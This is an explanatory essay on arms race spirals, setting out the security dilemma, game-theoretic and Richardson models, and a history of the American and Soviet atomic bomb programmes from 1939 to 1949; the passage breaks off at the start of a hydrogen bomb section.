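# How building a weapon to forestall a rival can push the rival to build it

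## What an action-reaction spiral is, and what theory predicts

An action-reaction spiral is a sequence in which each side's weapons programme responds to a real or expected programme on the other side and prompts another in return. Scholars of international relations use the idea to explain how two states can end up with larger arsenals, higher costs and less security than either wanted. Robert McNamara, then US defence secretary, described an "action-reaction phenomenon" in 1967. Writers have since applied the term to nuclear weapons and missile defences, anti-satellite missiles and, more recently, artificial intelligence in the United States and China.

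A spiral can begin before the rival has built anything. In preemptive weapons development, a state builds a weapon mainly because it expects a rival to build it, which may give the rival a reason to start that it lacked before. This differs from a preemptive strike, in which a state starts a war because it thinks an enemy is about to attack. Weapons development takes years, rather than the hours or days of a strike, and may never lead to war.

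Whether the first state could have avoided the race by not building the weapon depends on why the rival builds. A rival acting out of fear might have held back too, but one that meant to build in any case would have become the only state with the weapon.

### The security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He argued that when groups live side by side with no authority above them, each has to worry that another will attack or dominate it, even if none intends to. Each group therefore acquires power to escape the power of the others, which makes the others less secure and leads them to prepare for the worst. Since no group ever feels entirely safe, the process does not stop, and Herz called it a "vicious circle of security and power accumulation".

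Herbert Butterfield, a British historian, reached a similar idea at the same time by a different route. In *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict* (1950), he observed that people in the middle of a war see only the enemy's sins, while historians looking back long afterwards often find two parties that were each half right, one too wilful and the other too proud, caught in a "terrible predicament". His 1951 book *History and Human Relations* gave a psychological explanation. Booth and Wheeler explain in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma* (2008) that Butterfield's "irreducible dilemma" was that leaders cannot enter into the other side's fear of them. They know their own motives are peaceful and cannot see how anyone could doubt it. According to *To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place* (2008), an article on Herz, Butterfield saw no prospect of statesmen overcoming this mutual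 suspicion.

Most later work uses the definition of the security dilemma from *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), by the American political scientist Robert Jervis, which is that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Inside a country, people can usually protect themselves without threatening others, for example by putting bars on their windows. But a navy large enough to keep Britain's shipping lanes open could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies, whatever the British intended. Before the First World War the foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis judged this half correct. The German navy was indeed a weapon against Britain, but the British often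 overlooked how vulnerable German colonies and trade were to the Royal Navy.

Like weapons, military alerts and new alliances can set off the process, according to the Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the ‘Security Dilemma’?* (2022).

Booth and Wheeler break the leaders' problem into two decisions. Leaders must first judge whether the other side is protecting itself or means to change the existing order. Then they must choose a response, which can aim to deter or to reassure. Misplaced suspicion creates hostility that neither side intended, and misplaced trust leaves a state open to coercion. Booth and Wheeler use "dilemma" only for these decisions, and "security paradox" for the loss of safety that both sides can then suffer. Most writers use "security dilemma" for both.

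Jervis thought the dilemma is most severe when leaders do not know it exists. If they assume that a rival understands their weapons to be defensive, they take any complaint from the rival as proof of bad intent. He illustrated this with the 1949 US Senate hearings on the NATO treaty. Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation claiming the treaty was aimed at it should remember the Biblical line that the guilty flee when no one pursues them. Senator Tom Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which only burglars need fear. Neither man considered that the Soviet government might be afraid without having any plan to attack.

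### A two-player example

Jervis started with Rousseau's stag hunt. Hunters who cooperate all eat stag, which they like best, but if one chases a rabbit, the rest get nothing. The same structure applies to two states deciding whether to build a new weapon. The table gives one state's payoffs, and the rival's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Rival restrains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
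| State restrains | 4 | 0 |
| State builds | 3 | 2 |

Both states like mutual restraint best. Let *p* be one state's estimate of the probability that its rival will show restraint. The expected payoff is 4*p* for restraint and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, for building. Restraint is the better choice only if 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, which means *p* must be above 2/3. A state that puts the chance at 60 per cent will build, even though it would prefer that neither did. Its rival then gets 0 from restraint and 2 from building, so it builds too. Both end up with 2 instead of 4, and each can cite the other's weapon to justify its own.

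The threshold depends on how badly a state fares if it restrains alone. If that outcome is worth 1 instead of 0, because a state that falls behind can catch up, a probability above 1/2 is enough. If it is worth −10, because the weapon would be decisive for whoever got it first, the state must be more than 92 per cent sure (12/13) that its rival will hold back before restraint is the better choice. Jervis held that this fear of exploitation drives the dilemma more than anything else. Britain after the Napoleonic Wars, an island with stable politics, could wait for an aggressor to show itself. Austria, surrounded by strong powers, could not wait and had to meddle with its neighbours to feel safe.

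If the payoff for building alone rises from 3 to 5, building is worth 2 + 3*p*, which exceeds the 4*p* from restraint at every possible value of *p*. Even a state certain of its rival's restraint would do better by building. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, and in a single play both sides build.

Restraint can last in the second game if the game is repeated. Suppose each side restrains itself as long as the other has done so, and builds in every round after the first breach. A side that cheats gets 5 once and 2 in every later round, instead of the 4 per round it would get from continued restraint. Restraint holds if each side values the next round at least one-third as much as the present one. Each side must also be able to see what the other is doing, and there must be later rounds, which there would not be if a weapon settled the contest at once. Jervis therefore emphasized inspection and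 breaking one large bargain into many small ones, so that a single betrayal does little damage.

Officials have reasoned this way. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum by W. G. Nicholson about a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Nicholson expected Britain to gain a considerable defensive advantage if it alone built, and Russia to gain a considerable offensive one if it alone built. If both built, the advantages would cancel and Britain would have spent its money for nothing, but he thought that was still better than letting Russia build alone. He concluded that Britain would do better, on balance, to build, but did not mention the possibility that neither side would.

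### Four worlds

Jervis's main addition to Herz and Butterfield was to ask when the security dilemma is severe and when it is mild. He argued that this depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how easy it is to attack compared with how easy it is to defend, and on whether an observer can tell weapons for attack from weapons for defence. He combined these two variables to describe four possible worlds.

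| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive weapons look alike | "Doubly dangerous": arms races are likely, and peaceful states behave like aggressors. Closest case: Europe before 1914, as its leaders saw it. | The dilemma exists, but peaceful states can find compatible policies. Most periods of history come closest to this. |
| Observers can tell them apart | No dilemma, but aggression is possible. Peaceful states can arm differently from aggressors and get warning of an attack. | "Doubly stable": peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive forces. Europe before 1914, had its leaders understood their technology. |

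The balance between offence and defence involves two separate questions, which correspond to the difference between building first and striking first. One, which governs arms races, is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset a dollar of attacking forces. If it can spend less, it can restore its safety by adding less than the rival added, the rival's next step is smaller again, and the sequence dies out. The other, which governs crises, is whether, given the forces already in place, it is better to attack or to wait. Jervis noted that the two often go together, because states that find attacking forces the better buy also tend to find it attractive to use them first.

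Europe before 1914 appears twice in the table because its leaders misjudged whether technology favoured attack or defence. Bismarck's short, decisive wars had convinced generals that attacking worked, but trenches and machine guns then gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argued that if governments had known this beforehand, their armies would have run for their own trenches. When he applies his scheme to a real case, he therefore gives leaders' beliefs at the time as much weight as what their weapons could do.

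The second variable is more disputed. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman at the disarmament talks between the world wars, said that a weapon's character depends on "which end of it you are looking at". Booth and Wheeler broadly agree, noting that a shield seems defensive until someone uses it with a sword. The British foreign secretary Sir John Simon had answered that some weapons are clearly offensive or clearly defensive, even if no fine line separates the two. Jervis agreed with Simon. Fixed fortifications cannot occupy a neighbour's land, while heavy mobile guns are especially useful to a state that plans to break through them.

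Nuclear weapons reverse the usual labels of offensive and defensive. No state can protect its cities from a large nuclear attack, so each relies on a second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and retaliate. If one side could shield its cities, it could threaten the other without fear of retaliation. Jervis therefore classes city defences as offensive. He classes missiles hidden in submarines as defensive because they are hard to find and poorly suited to destroying each other.

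### Fear or ambition: the spiral and deterrence models

The discussion so far assumes that the rival would be content with the status quo. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis contrasts two models of the rival. In the spiral model, the rival arms out of fear. Charles Glaser, in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), summarises this as interaction between states seeking only security that fuels competition and strains their relations. A new weapon provokes such a rival, while restraint may calm it. In the deterrence model, the rival arms out of ambition. It sees restraint as weakness and exploits it, and only strength holds it back.

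According to a course handout published by MIT OpenCourseWare, the spiral model and the deterrence model both describe leaders who adopt a policy that leads to war because they wrongly expect it to make the other side comply. In the spiral model that policy is threats, and in the deterrence model it is concessions. Whether a threat or a concession is a mistake therefore depends on the rival. A separate set of lecture notes, also from MIT OpenCourseWare, reserves "spiral model" for conflicts that misperception feeds and treats spirals that come from security competition as a separate, tragic kind. The distinction matters for remedies because better information may end a misunderstanding, but two governments that understand each other perfectly may still be unable to trust each other.

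Jervis thought the spiral model was sometimes wrong. British leaders in the 1930s had concluded that needless hostility had helped cause the First World War, and they treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances. Their policy would have suited a Germany that was content with the status quo, but Hitler's Germany was not, and Jervis wrote that the policy "helped destroy Europe".

A harder objection is that leaders can never know which rival they face. Intentions change and governments fall, so a peaceful neighbour may not stay peaceful. Booth and Wheeler quote the political scientist Barry Posen's advice that states "must assume the worst because the worst is possible", and they call the broader view that states can never escape security competition "fatalist". In the two-player example, a state that follows Posen sets *p* at zero and always builds. Jervis in effect replies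 that a state that assumes the worst gives up the gains of restraint and can create the enemy it feared. How much uncertainty a state can tolerate depends on what happens if it guesses wrong, so the objection is strongest for weapons that might decide a war at once and weak for those that leave time to respond.

### Richardson's equations

The two-player example has a single decision. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and meteorologist who turned to the study of war, described a race as it unfolds. Let *x* and *y* be the two sides' levels of arms. Then

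dx/dt = ay − mx + g

dy/dt = bx − ny + h

The left-hand terms are the rates at which each side adds arms. The coefficients *a* and *b* measure how strongly each side reacts to the other's level of arms, *m* and *n* measure how much the burden of its own arms slows it down, and *g* and *h* stand for everything that would push it to arm even if the rival had nothing. Richardson thought of *g* and *h* as grievances, but they would also cover ambition or pressure from the armed forces.

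Set both speeds to zero and the levels at which the race comes to rest are

x = (ah + ng)/(mn − ab) and y = (bg + mh)/(mn − ab)

With all the coefficients positive, the two sides settle there only if the braking outweighs the reaction, meaning *mn* is greater than *ab*. With *a* = *b* = 0.5, *m* = *n* = 1 and *g* = *h* = 10, both settle at 20. Without any reaction (*a* = *b* = 0), each would settle at 10, so half of each arsenal exists only because the two sides react to each other.

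If *g* rises to 16 because the first side finds a new reason to arm, the levels become 28 and 24. The rival adds 4, although its own motives have not changed. The first side adds 8, of which 6 is for its new reason and 2 is a response to the rival's increase. If the first side instead always overestimates the rival's level by 10, the effect is the same as adding 5 to the original *g*, and the levels settle at about 26.7 and 23.3.

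With *a* = *b* = 1.2, there is no stable level. The product *ab* is 1.44 and *mn* is 1, so each response is larger than the braking can absorb, and both sides keep arming without limit unless something outside the equations stops them, such as a lack of money, a treaty or a war. Jervis described the opposite condition, in which defence is cheap and each reaction is smaller than the move that caused it. He thought Richardson's theory fitted the years before 1914 well, when each side sharply raised its defence budget in response to increases by the other. Researchers who have fitted the equations to other arms races have had mixed results.

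The equations also show why arms levels alone cannot identify a spiral. Three different kinds of rival could all have an arms level of 20 when the first side is also at 20. Their levels diverge only when the first side holds back, here by cutting *g* from 10 to 4.

| Rival | *b* | *h* | First side's level afterwards | Rival's level afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms partly from fear | 0.5 | 10 | 12 | 16 |
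| Arms for its own reasons | 0 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| Exploits restraint | −0.5 | 30 | 15.2 | 22.4 |

Richardson took *b* to be positive. A negative *b* is one way to write the deterrence model in his notation, because it means the rival builds more when it faces fewer arms. In the middle row, only the first side reacts to the other, though its officials would feel they were in a race.

### Other reasons to build

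Ambition is the most obvious alternative to fear as an explanation for a rival's arming. Jervis gives an example in which the choice of weapon can indicate the motive. Germany needed tanks whether or not France had them, because nothing else offered a way through the French lines, while France needed them only because Germany had them. Neville Chamberlain drew a similar inference in January 1939. When Mussolini told him that Hitler was arming for defence, Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for any combination of powers to attack successfully, and asked why it wanted more arms. Jervis warned that such inferences can go wrong because states underestimate how threatening they look to others.

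Some states, including great powers, build weapons for prestige. Winston Churchill, as First Lord of the Admiralty, complained that small countries were buying great warships they did not need for their safety, "so as to play a part in world affairs". In the 1970s, some strategists wanted the United States to match Soviet missile numbers even if its ability to retaliate was safe, because other countries might see a smaller number as a sign of decline. A contest over prestige can look like a spiral from outside because each side responds to the other, but fear of attack plays little part in it.

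Pressure to build weapons can also come from within a state. Armed services want new equipment, designers want to see their designs built, and firms want contracts. People in these organisations have good reason to talk about the rival, because its programme is the best argument for their own budget. Jervis mentions the military-industrial complex only briefly, saying that it leads a state to value arms for their own sake and makes cooperation especially hard for states that are otherwise content.

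Two countries can also start similar programmes at about the same time without either having caused the other, because their scientists may read the same papers and see the same possibility within months of one another. The purpose of research can also be unclear. Jervis notes that a state may study ways of hunting submarines simply to learn what the other side might be able to do to its own submarines. The other side would find it hard to distinguish that study from preparation for an attack.

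These motives mix, and at times they cannot be separated even in principle. Historians have long argued over whether Germany went to war in 1914 to become a world power or to protect a weakening position. Jervis thought the question partly misleading because German leaders believed attacking was the best way to do both, so ambition and fear led to the same decision. The practical task is still to find out how much of the rival's effort would have disappeared if the first state had not built its weapon. Four questions help answer this.

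1. Did the reaction follow the action? A programme that was under way before the rival's leaders knew of the other side's weapon cannot have been a response to it. It may still have been a response to a weapon they expected, so the dates that count are those on which they learned of the programme or began to suspect it.
2. Do internal records show fear of the rival? Minutes and private letters are better evidence than speeches, which have an audience. Even in private, officials who want a programme have a motive to exaggerate the threat.
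3. Does the design answer the rival's weapon? A missile built to get past a particular defence points to reaction. A copy of the rival's weapon is harder to read, since states copy from fear, for prestige and because a design has been shown to work.
4. What happened when one side held back? This comes closest to measuring *b* directly, and it is the rarest kind of evidence. The restraint has to be real, the rival has to be able to see it and believe it, and enough time has to pass for programmes already under way to change course.

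## The atomic bomb: from fear of a German weapon to the Soviet crash programme, 1939 to 1949

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of the uranium nucleus, in December 1938. Within months, physicists in several countries realised that if each fission set off more, the chain reaction might power a bomb. The Stanford historian David Holloway counts four governments that made a decision about such a weapon during the Second World War (*David Holloway’s Interview*, Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018). Britain and the United States chose to build it, the Soviet Union set up a research project, and Germany chose not to go ahead. The Americans began because they feared a German bomb that was never built. The American bomb then led Stalin to turn a small research project into the Soviet state's first priority.

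### The fear of a German bomb

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, drafted a letter to President Roosevelt, dated 2 August 1939, which Albert Einstein signed. They warned that a uranium bomb might be possible and mentioned two signs of German interest. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over, and the son of a senior official in the German foreign ministry worked at a Berlin institute where physicists were repeating American uranium experiments. Neither fact proved that Germany had a weapons programme. Roosevelt set up a small committee, which began with a grant of $6,000.

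The refugees' fear of a Nazi bomb had some basis, since the German army took control of uranium research that September. According to Plokhy's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*, German physicists were also increasingly worried about an American bomb, and Werner Heisenberg, the leading figure in the German project, worried most of all.

Two more refugees, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, turned the idea into a practical proposal at the University of Birmingham in early 1940. They calculated that a bomb would need only kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which is uranium made up mostly of the rare isotope that fissions most easily. Others had assumed it would take tons. Their case for building the bomb rested almost entirely on the possibility that Germans would make the same calculation. They argued that no shelter would protect people from such a weapon, so the best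 defence was the ability to reply in kind, and that Britain should start at once even if it never meant to attack with it.

The British government asked six physicists, the MAUD committee, to check the argument. In July 1941 they reported that a bomb was feasible with about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium and would take two or three years. They added that it would be worth building even if the war ended first, because no nation would want to be without so decisive a weapon. Their report led Churchill to approve a British bomb. Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, described the findings that October to Roosevelt, who told him to explore further. In 1942 the US army took over the work as the Manhattan Project, under General Leslie Groves.

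For a decisive weapon, the two-player example called for more than 92 per cent confidence in the rival's restraint, and nobody in 1941 could be that sure Hitler would hold back. Germany did hold back, but not because other countries had. When Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked Heisenberg in 1942 what money and resources he needed, Heisenberg named such a small sum that Speer decided the scientists were not serious. Holloway has seen an estimate that the whole German project involved about 1,000 people.

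Historians still disagree about whether Heisenberg knew how little uranium a bomb needed. The writer Thomas Powers argues that he knew and hid it. Others think he never worked out the amount, and Peierls, his former assistant, said he was bad at arithmetic. Holloway also mentions a middle position, that Heisenberg was not eager for a bomb and never tried to find out what one required. After the war the British held Heisenberg and his colleagues at Farm Hall, a house with hidden microphones. There he at first refused to believe the news of Hiroshima and was unclear about how much material such a bomb would take.

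The Manhattan Project was meant to forestall a German bomb, but it could not have provoked the Germans because they learned almost nothing about it.

### Why the work continued

By early 1944 British intelligence officers had concluded that Germany had no large effort to build a bomb. Groves wanted firmer proof and sent the Alsos Mission, a team of soldiers and scientists, into Europe behind the advancing armies. In November 1944, eight months before the first American test, the team seized the papers of the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker in Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, concluded from them that the Germans had not achieved a chain reaction and had no bomb in prospect.

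Work did not slow down. The project employed more than 100,000 people, and the United States was still fighting Japan. Roosevelt and Churchill had already agreed in September 1944 that they might use the bomb against the Japanese.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, had joined because he thought only the threat of retaliation would stop Hitler from using a bomb. When he heard late in 1944 that the Germans had given up trying to build one, he, unlike his colleagues, asked to leave, and he left on Christmas Eve. In a 1985 account, he wrote that most of them had stayed out of scientific curiosity. He said some hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others agreed with him but feared for their careers.

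Rotblat also recalled Groves saying at a dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat's memory may be unreliable after four decades, but Groves testified in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy within about two weeks of taking charge. Fear of Germany explains the start of the American project much better than its completion.

### Soviet research before Hiroshima

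Soviet physicists thought of a bomb without knowing that anyone else was working on one. The Radium Institute (1940) assessed a proposal for a weapon by two physicists from Kharkov. In February 1941 Maslov (1941), a scientist at their institute, used *About Necessity to Organize Activities in the Use of Atomic Energy* to urge the defence commissar to organise military work. Yulii Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich calculated that a bomb would take about 10 kilograms of uranium, relying on the same published paper by Peierls that had led him and Frisch to their own figure. Nearly all this research stopped when Germany invaded in June 1941.

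A Soviet agent passed the MAUD report to Moscow in October 1941. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that nothing happened because the German army was approaching Moscow and a bomb three years away was no help. Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, also suspected that the British had planted the report.

American physicists had withheld new work on nuclear physics to keep it from Germany. Georgii Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, noticed that American journals had stopped printing such work and reached the same conclusion, correctly, that the United States had a secret project. He wrote to Stalin in April 1942 to urge a Soviet programme. The letter probably would not have been enough by itself, according to a 1995 review of Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books. Stalin's government also had the British papers and intelligence about German work.

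On 28 September 1942 Stalin approved a modest start to uranium research. The Soviet State Defense Committee's *Decree No. 2352 cc* (1942) required the Academy of Sciences to resume research, set up a laboratory, separate enough uranium-235 for physics experiments, and report by 1 April 1943 on whether a uranium bomb or uranium fuel was possible. It did not order the Academy to build a weapon. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist the government put in charge, doubted that he could produce anything in time for the war and wondered whether the work was a sensible use of his time.

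After officials showed him the MAUD report in late 1942, he changed his mind and wrote that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet scientists had thought. But in 1944 his laboratory still had only about 100 people, including support staff. That September he wrote to Beria to plead for more backing, according to the Wilson Center.

Stalin put Beria in charge of the atomic project in December 1944. Radchenko, in *Did Hiroshima Save Japan From Soviet Occupation*, reads this as a sign that Stalin was determined not to let the United States get too far ahead. Holloway notes that Beria was always looking for new things to control, so the change may have been partly due to Kremlin politics. Work sped up, but in May 1945 Beria and Kurchatov asked for only 400 more people for the laboratory. Holloway estimates that the whole project had about 1,000 people or fewer in early 1945, roughly as many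 as the German one. The Soviet government had not yet prospected for uranium and did not know where it would get enough.

By then Stalin had known about the Western project for more than two years, but evidently that alone had not led him to start a crash programme while he was fighting Germany.

### From Potsdam to the crash programme

At the Potsdam conference on 24 July 1945, Truman told Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. Truman remembered Stalin replying that he hoped the Americans would use it against Japan. The British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, heard him say only thank you, and Stalin's interpreter recalled a nod. In private, Stalin told his advisers that the Americans wanted to raise the price and that "we've got to work on Kurchatov and hurry things up", in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's version. Three Soviet officials who were there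 recorded similar remarks in their memoirs. But Holloway has found no sign that Stalin changed his plans for entering the war against Japan, as he might have if he had expected the bomb to end it.

The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August. Two days later Stalin met the American ambassador, Averell Harriman. The Open University's *How did the USSR react to the bombing of Hiroshima* includes the embassy's record of the meeting. Stalin said that Soviet scientists had tried to make a bomb but had not succeeded, and that the American effort must have been very expensive. Harriman agreed and said it had cost over two billion dollars.

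On 20 August, exactly two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed the decree that turned the laboratory project into a state industry. The Soviet State Defense Committee (1945) created a nine-man Special Committee under Beria, with only two scientists on it, Kurchatov and Pyotr Kapitsa. Its job included finding uranium at home and abroad, building the plants and producing a bomb. The decree changed the project's claim on resources in several ways:

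- The committee decided how much money, labour and material the project needed, and the state planners had to put those amounts in the budget under a special heading.
- A new body, the First Main Directorate, ran the institutes and factories and did not have to register its staff with the financial authorities.
- Boris Vannikov gave up his post as munitions commissar to run the directorate, and no other organisation could interfere in its work or even ask about it without permission.
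- Beria took charge of all foreign intelligence on uranium and atomic bombs.

Stalin repeated the message to Kurchatov in person on 25 January 1946. According to Kurchatov's *Notes on the discussion* (1946), Stalin told him to work "on a Russian scale", promised every assistance and offered scientists country houses and cars. Two English translations of the notes contradict each other. In one, Stalin wanted the work done quickly and crudely, while in the other, *Handwritten notes by Igor V. Kurchatov* (1946), he said that speed and crudeness were unnecessary. The first reading is more plausible, because Stalin went on to say that great inventions such as the steam locomotive had all been crude at first, and both versions end with a request for a list of measures to speed up the work.

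In April 1946 the Soviet government founded a weapons laboratory, its counterpart to Los Alamos. On 21 June it ordered the laboratory to have a plutonium bomb ready for testing by 1 January 1948 and a uranium bomb by 1 June. Goncharov, Komov and Stepanov's *The Russian Nuclear Declassification Project* describes how the laboratory could put up buildings without approved plans or cost estimates, and how its workers received extra food while the country still had rationing. The Soviet Union had lost 26 or 27 million people in the war, yet by 1951 over 600,000 people were working on its bomb in some way. About 200,000 of them mined uranium in Eastern Europe, mostly in East Germany, and more than 200,000 worked in construction. Prisoners did much of the building and mining inside the Soviet Union.

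The Soviet scientists missed every deadline, including Kurchatov's first target of 1947. On 29 August 1949 they exploded a plutonium bomb with a yield of about 20 kilotons near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. This was sooner than most American officials had expected, and the surprise helped push Truman towards the hydrogen bomb.

### The bomb, its use and the spies

The first American test, on 16 July 1945, came only three weeks before Hiroshima, so it is hard to separate the effect on Stalin of the Americans having the bomb from the effect of their using it. Memoirs are the only evidence that he intended to hurry in the days after Potsdam, while written orders and a new budget date from after Hiroshima. Holloway thinks the attack shocked Stalin because the bomb was more destructive than he had expected. Soviet agents had predicted a yield of 5 kilotons for the test, about a third of what the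 Hiroshima bomb produced. Radchenko considers the attack less of a shock than people usually suppose, since Stalin already knew about the research, but he too dates the all-out push from Hiroshima. The attack probably decided when the crash programme began. A successful test without an attack would have been a weaker incentive, though Holloway believes Stalin would have wanted his own bomb in either case.

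The American success also showed Soviet planners that a bomb could work. Before July 1945 nobody could be certain of this, and a poor country risked spending a fortune on a failure. The planners learned more from the Smyth Report, the technical history that the US government published within days of Hiroshima.

Espionage helped the Soviet programme in two ways. The British papers of 1941 gave Stalin warning, and without them the research of 1942 might have started later or not at all. After Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team, reached Los Alamos in 1944, he supplied design information that Soviet scientists could not yet have obtained themselves. He told them that plutonium fissions spontaneously too often for a simple gun-type bomb to work, and described the alternative, in which explosives crush a ball of plutonium inwards. Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov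 copied the American design because they were under pressure to finish quickly. Their decision to copy it is little evidence of whether fear or prestige lay behind that pressure.

How much time Fuchs saved is disputed. Some Russian scientists say a year at most. Goncharov and colleagues think the stolen designs alone made the 1946 timetable possible, but stress that Soviet scientists still checked everything by experiment. Scientists and intelligence officers in Russia had been fighting bitterly over the credit, as Holloway observed in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996), so both sides' estimates call for caution. Documents are still being released, including a 14-page memorandum, reported by TASS (2025), in which Kurchatov discussed methods of enriching uranium.

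Shortages of plutonium and uranium suggest that espionage saved the Soviet programme only a modest amount of time. Soviet engineers had to shut their first plutonium production reactor for a year, and their plants produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. The shortage of uranium in 1945 was just as serious. That spring, Khariton's search party had found 100 tons of uranium oxide in the German town of Neustadt, which Kurchatov thought had saved them a year on their first experimental reactor. If a lack of plutonium held up the test until 1949, slower design work without Fuchs's information might have delayed it less than the value of that information would suggest. Holloway thinks Soviet physicists could have built a bomb without the spies, but more slowly.

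### What Stalin feared

Holloway found that Stalin's immediate fear in 1945 was that the United States would use its atomic monopoly to dictate the postwar settlement. James Byrnes, the US secretary of state, gave him some reason to think so at a meeting of foreign ministers in London that September, when he joked to his Soviet counterpart, Vyacheslav Molotov, that he might pull an atomic bomb out of his hip pocket. Stalin advised Molotov to show "complete adamancy". But Stalin did not expect an American attack that year. He was demobilising his army and thought the next great war would come in 20 or 30 years, once Germany and Japan had recovered.

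Radchenko argues that Stalin wanted the bomb mainly for great-power status and thought little of its military value. In November 1945 Stalin told the Polish communist Władysław Gomułka that armies, not atomic bombs, decided wars. This could have been bravado, since he had good reason to play the weapon down until he had one. Fear of coercion and desire for status are hard to separate here, because both came from lacking a weapon the United States had. Either way, the American bomb changed what Stalin thought he needed. He also expected a war with a revived Germany or Japan, but that reason to arm did not depend on the American bomb, so it belongs in the *h* of Richardson's equations.

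Many Soviet scientists accepted the case for balance. Andrei Sakharov, later the country's best-known dissident, wrote in 1988 that he and his colleagues had thought their work "absolutely necessary as a means of achieving a balance in the world". *The development of the first Soviet atomic bomb* (Goncharov and Ryabev, 2001) likewise calls the 1949 test a major step towards a parity that brought stability. Both judgements came long afterwards, from people who had worked in the programme or ran its successors.

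### Warnings and proposals for control

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr was among the first to foresee a nuclear arms race. In 1944 he urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell Stalin about the bomb before they used it, so that the common danger could become a basis for cooperation. In September they rejected his proposal and ordered an inquiry into his activities, in the same agreement in which they considered using the bomb on Japan.

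The Franck Report of 11 June 1945, written by seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory and named after their chairman, James Franck, argued that the United States could not keep its monopoly because the basic science was common knowledge. It warned that without an international agreement, the race would begin in earnest no later than the morning after the first demonstration of the weapon. Other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American lead. The report proposed showing the bomb to foreign representatives in a desert or on a barren island before any military use. A panel that included Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, replied that it could suggest no demonstration likely to end the war. The report's estimate was nearly right, since the Soviet test came four years and three weeks after Hiroshima. But a harmless demonstration would also have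 shown Stalin that the bomb worked, so the plan depended on the agreement that was supposed to follow.

The Interim Committee, which advised Truman on atomic policy, recommended telling Stalin in advance that the United States was working on the bomb and hoped to discuss its future. Truman made only a vague remark to Stalin at Potsdam. Holloway thinks a franker statement might have eased some of the later bitterness, but admits that Stalin might have heard it as a threat.

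Henry Stimson, the US secretary of war, made the most direct proposal in a memorandum to Truman on 11 September 1945. He wanted Washington to approach Moscow directly, after consulting Britain, and offer to stop making bombs if the British and Soviet governments did the same. He warned that if the Americans negotiated with the bomb "rather ostentatiously on our hip", Soviet distrust would grow and a desperate secret arms race would follow. He thought that whether the Soviet Union took four years or twenty to build a bomb mattered less than whether it was a willing partner by then. Truman's cabinet split over the idea on 21 September, and Truman never made the offer. Stalin had signed his decree three weeks before Stimson wrote, so even a prompt approach would have had to stop a programme that had already begun.

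The United States and the Soviet Union then held no substantive talks about the bomb until the United Nations took it up in June 1946. The financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan on 14 June. Under it, an international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activity and inspect every country. No state could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only in stages, once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning atomic weapons and destroying existing bombs within three months, before any inspection system was in place. On 1 July the Americans tested an atomic bomb at Bikini in the Pacific in front of foreign observers, two of them Soviet. The UN commission approved Baruch's approach in December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it was never put into effect.

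### Whether Stalin would have accepted control

The Baruch Plan very probably had little chance of success, judging by the dates. The Soviet government set its bomb deadlines on 21 June 1946, one week after Baruch spoke and two days after Gromyko proposed abolishing atomic weapons. In November Dekanozov (1946), a senior Soviet diplomat, cabled Stalin that the American ambassador had told him Truman was interested in controlling nuclear energy. But Stalin suspected that control was a way to make the American monopoly permanent. Holloway concluded that Stalin would have refused the plan even without the clause on the veto. For Moscow, the plan meant opening a closed country to inspectors while the Americans still had their bombs.

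The failure of Baruch's terms does not prove that Stimson's would have failed. Stalin still hoped for cooperation with the United States in August 1945. Radchenko points out that Stalin called off a landing on the Japanese island of Hokkaido that month after Truman objected, though Soviet forces were ready, because he wanted Washington to respect the Yalta agreement on how to divide the gains in the Far East. He might have received an early offer to stop production with less hostility than he showed a year later. But he would still have had to accept a world in which American scientists knew how to make the bomb and Soviet scientists did not. Holloway largely agreed with Bohr when he began *Stalin and the Bomb*, but by the end he could not believe that Stalin would have seen the weapon as a common danger.

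American restraint might have made more difference earlier, before there was a bomb to control. If the Manhattan Project had stopped in late 1944, when its leaders learned that Germany was not close to a bomb, Stalin would not have had Hiroshima to respond to or proof that spending on a bomb would produce one. He would still have had Kurchatov's laboratory, the stolen British papers and an expectation of another great war. His inaction between 1942 and 1945 suggests that the Soviet work could have stayed small for years. But his government was then fighting for survival and had few resources to spare, a limit that peace would have removed.

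## The hydrogen bomb, 1949 to 1955

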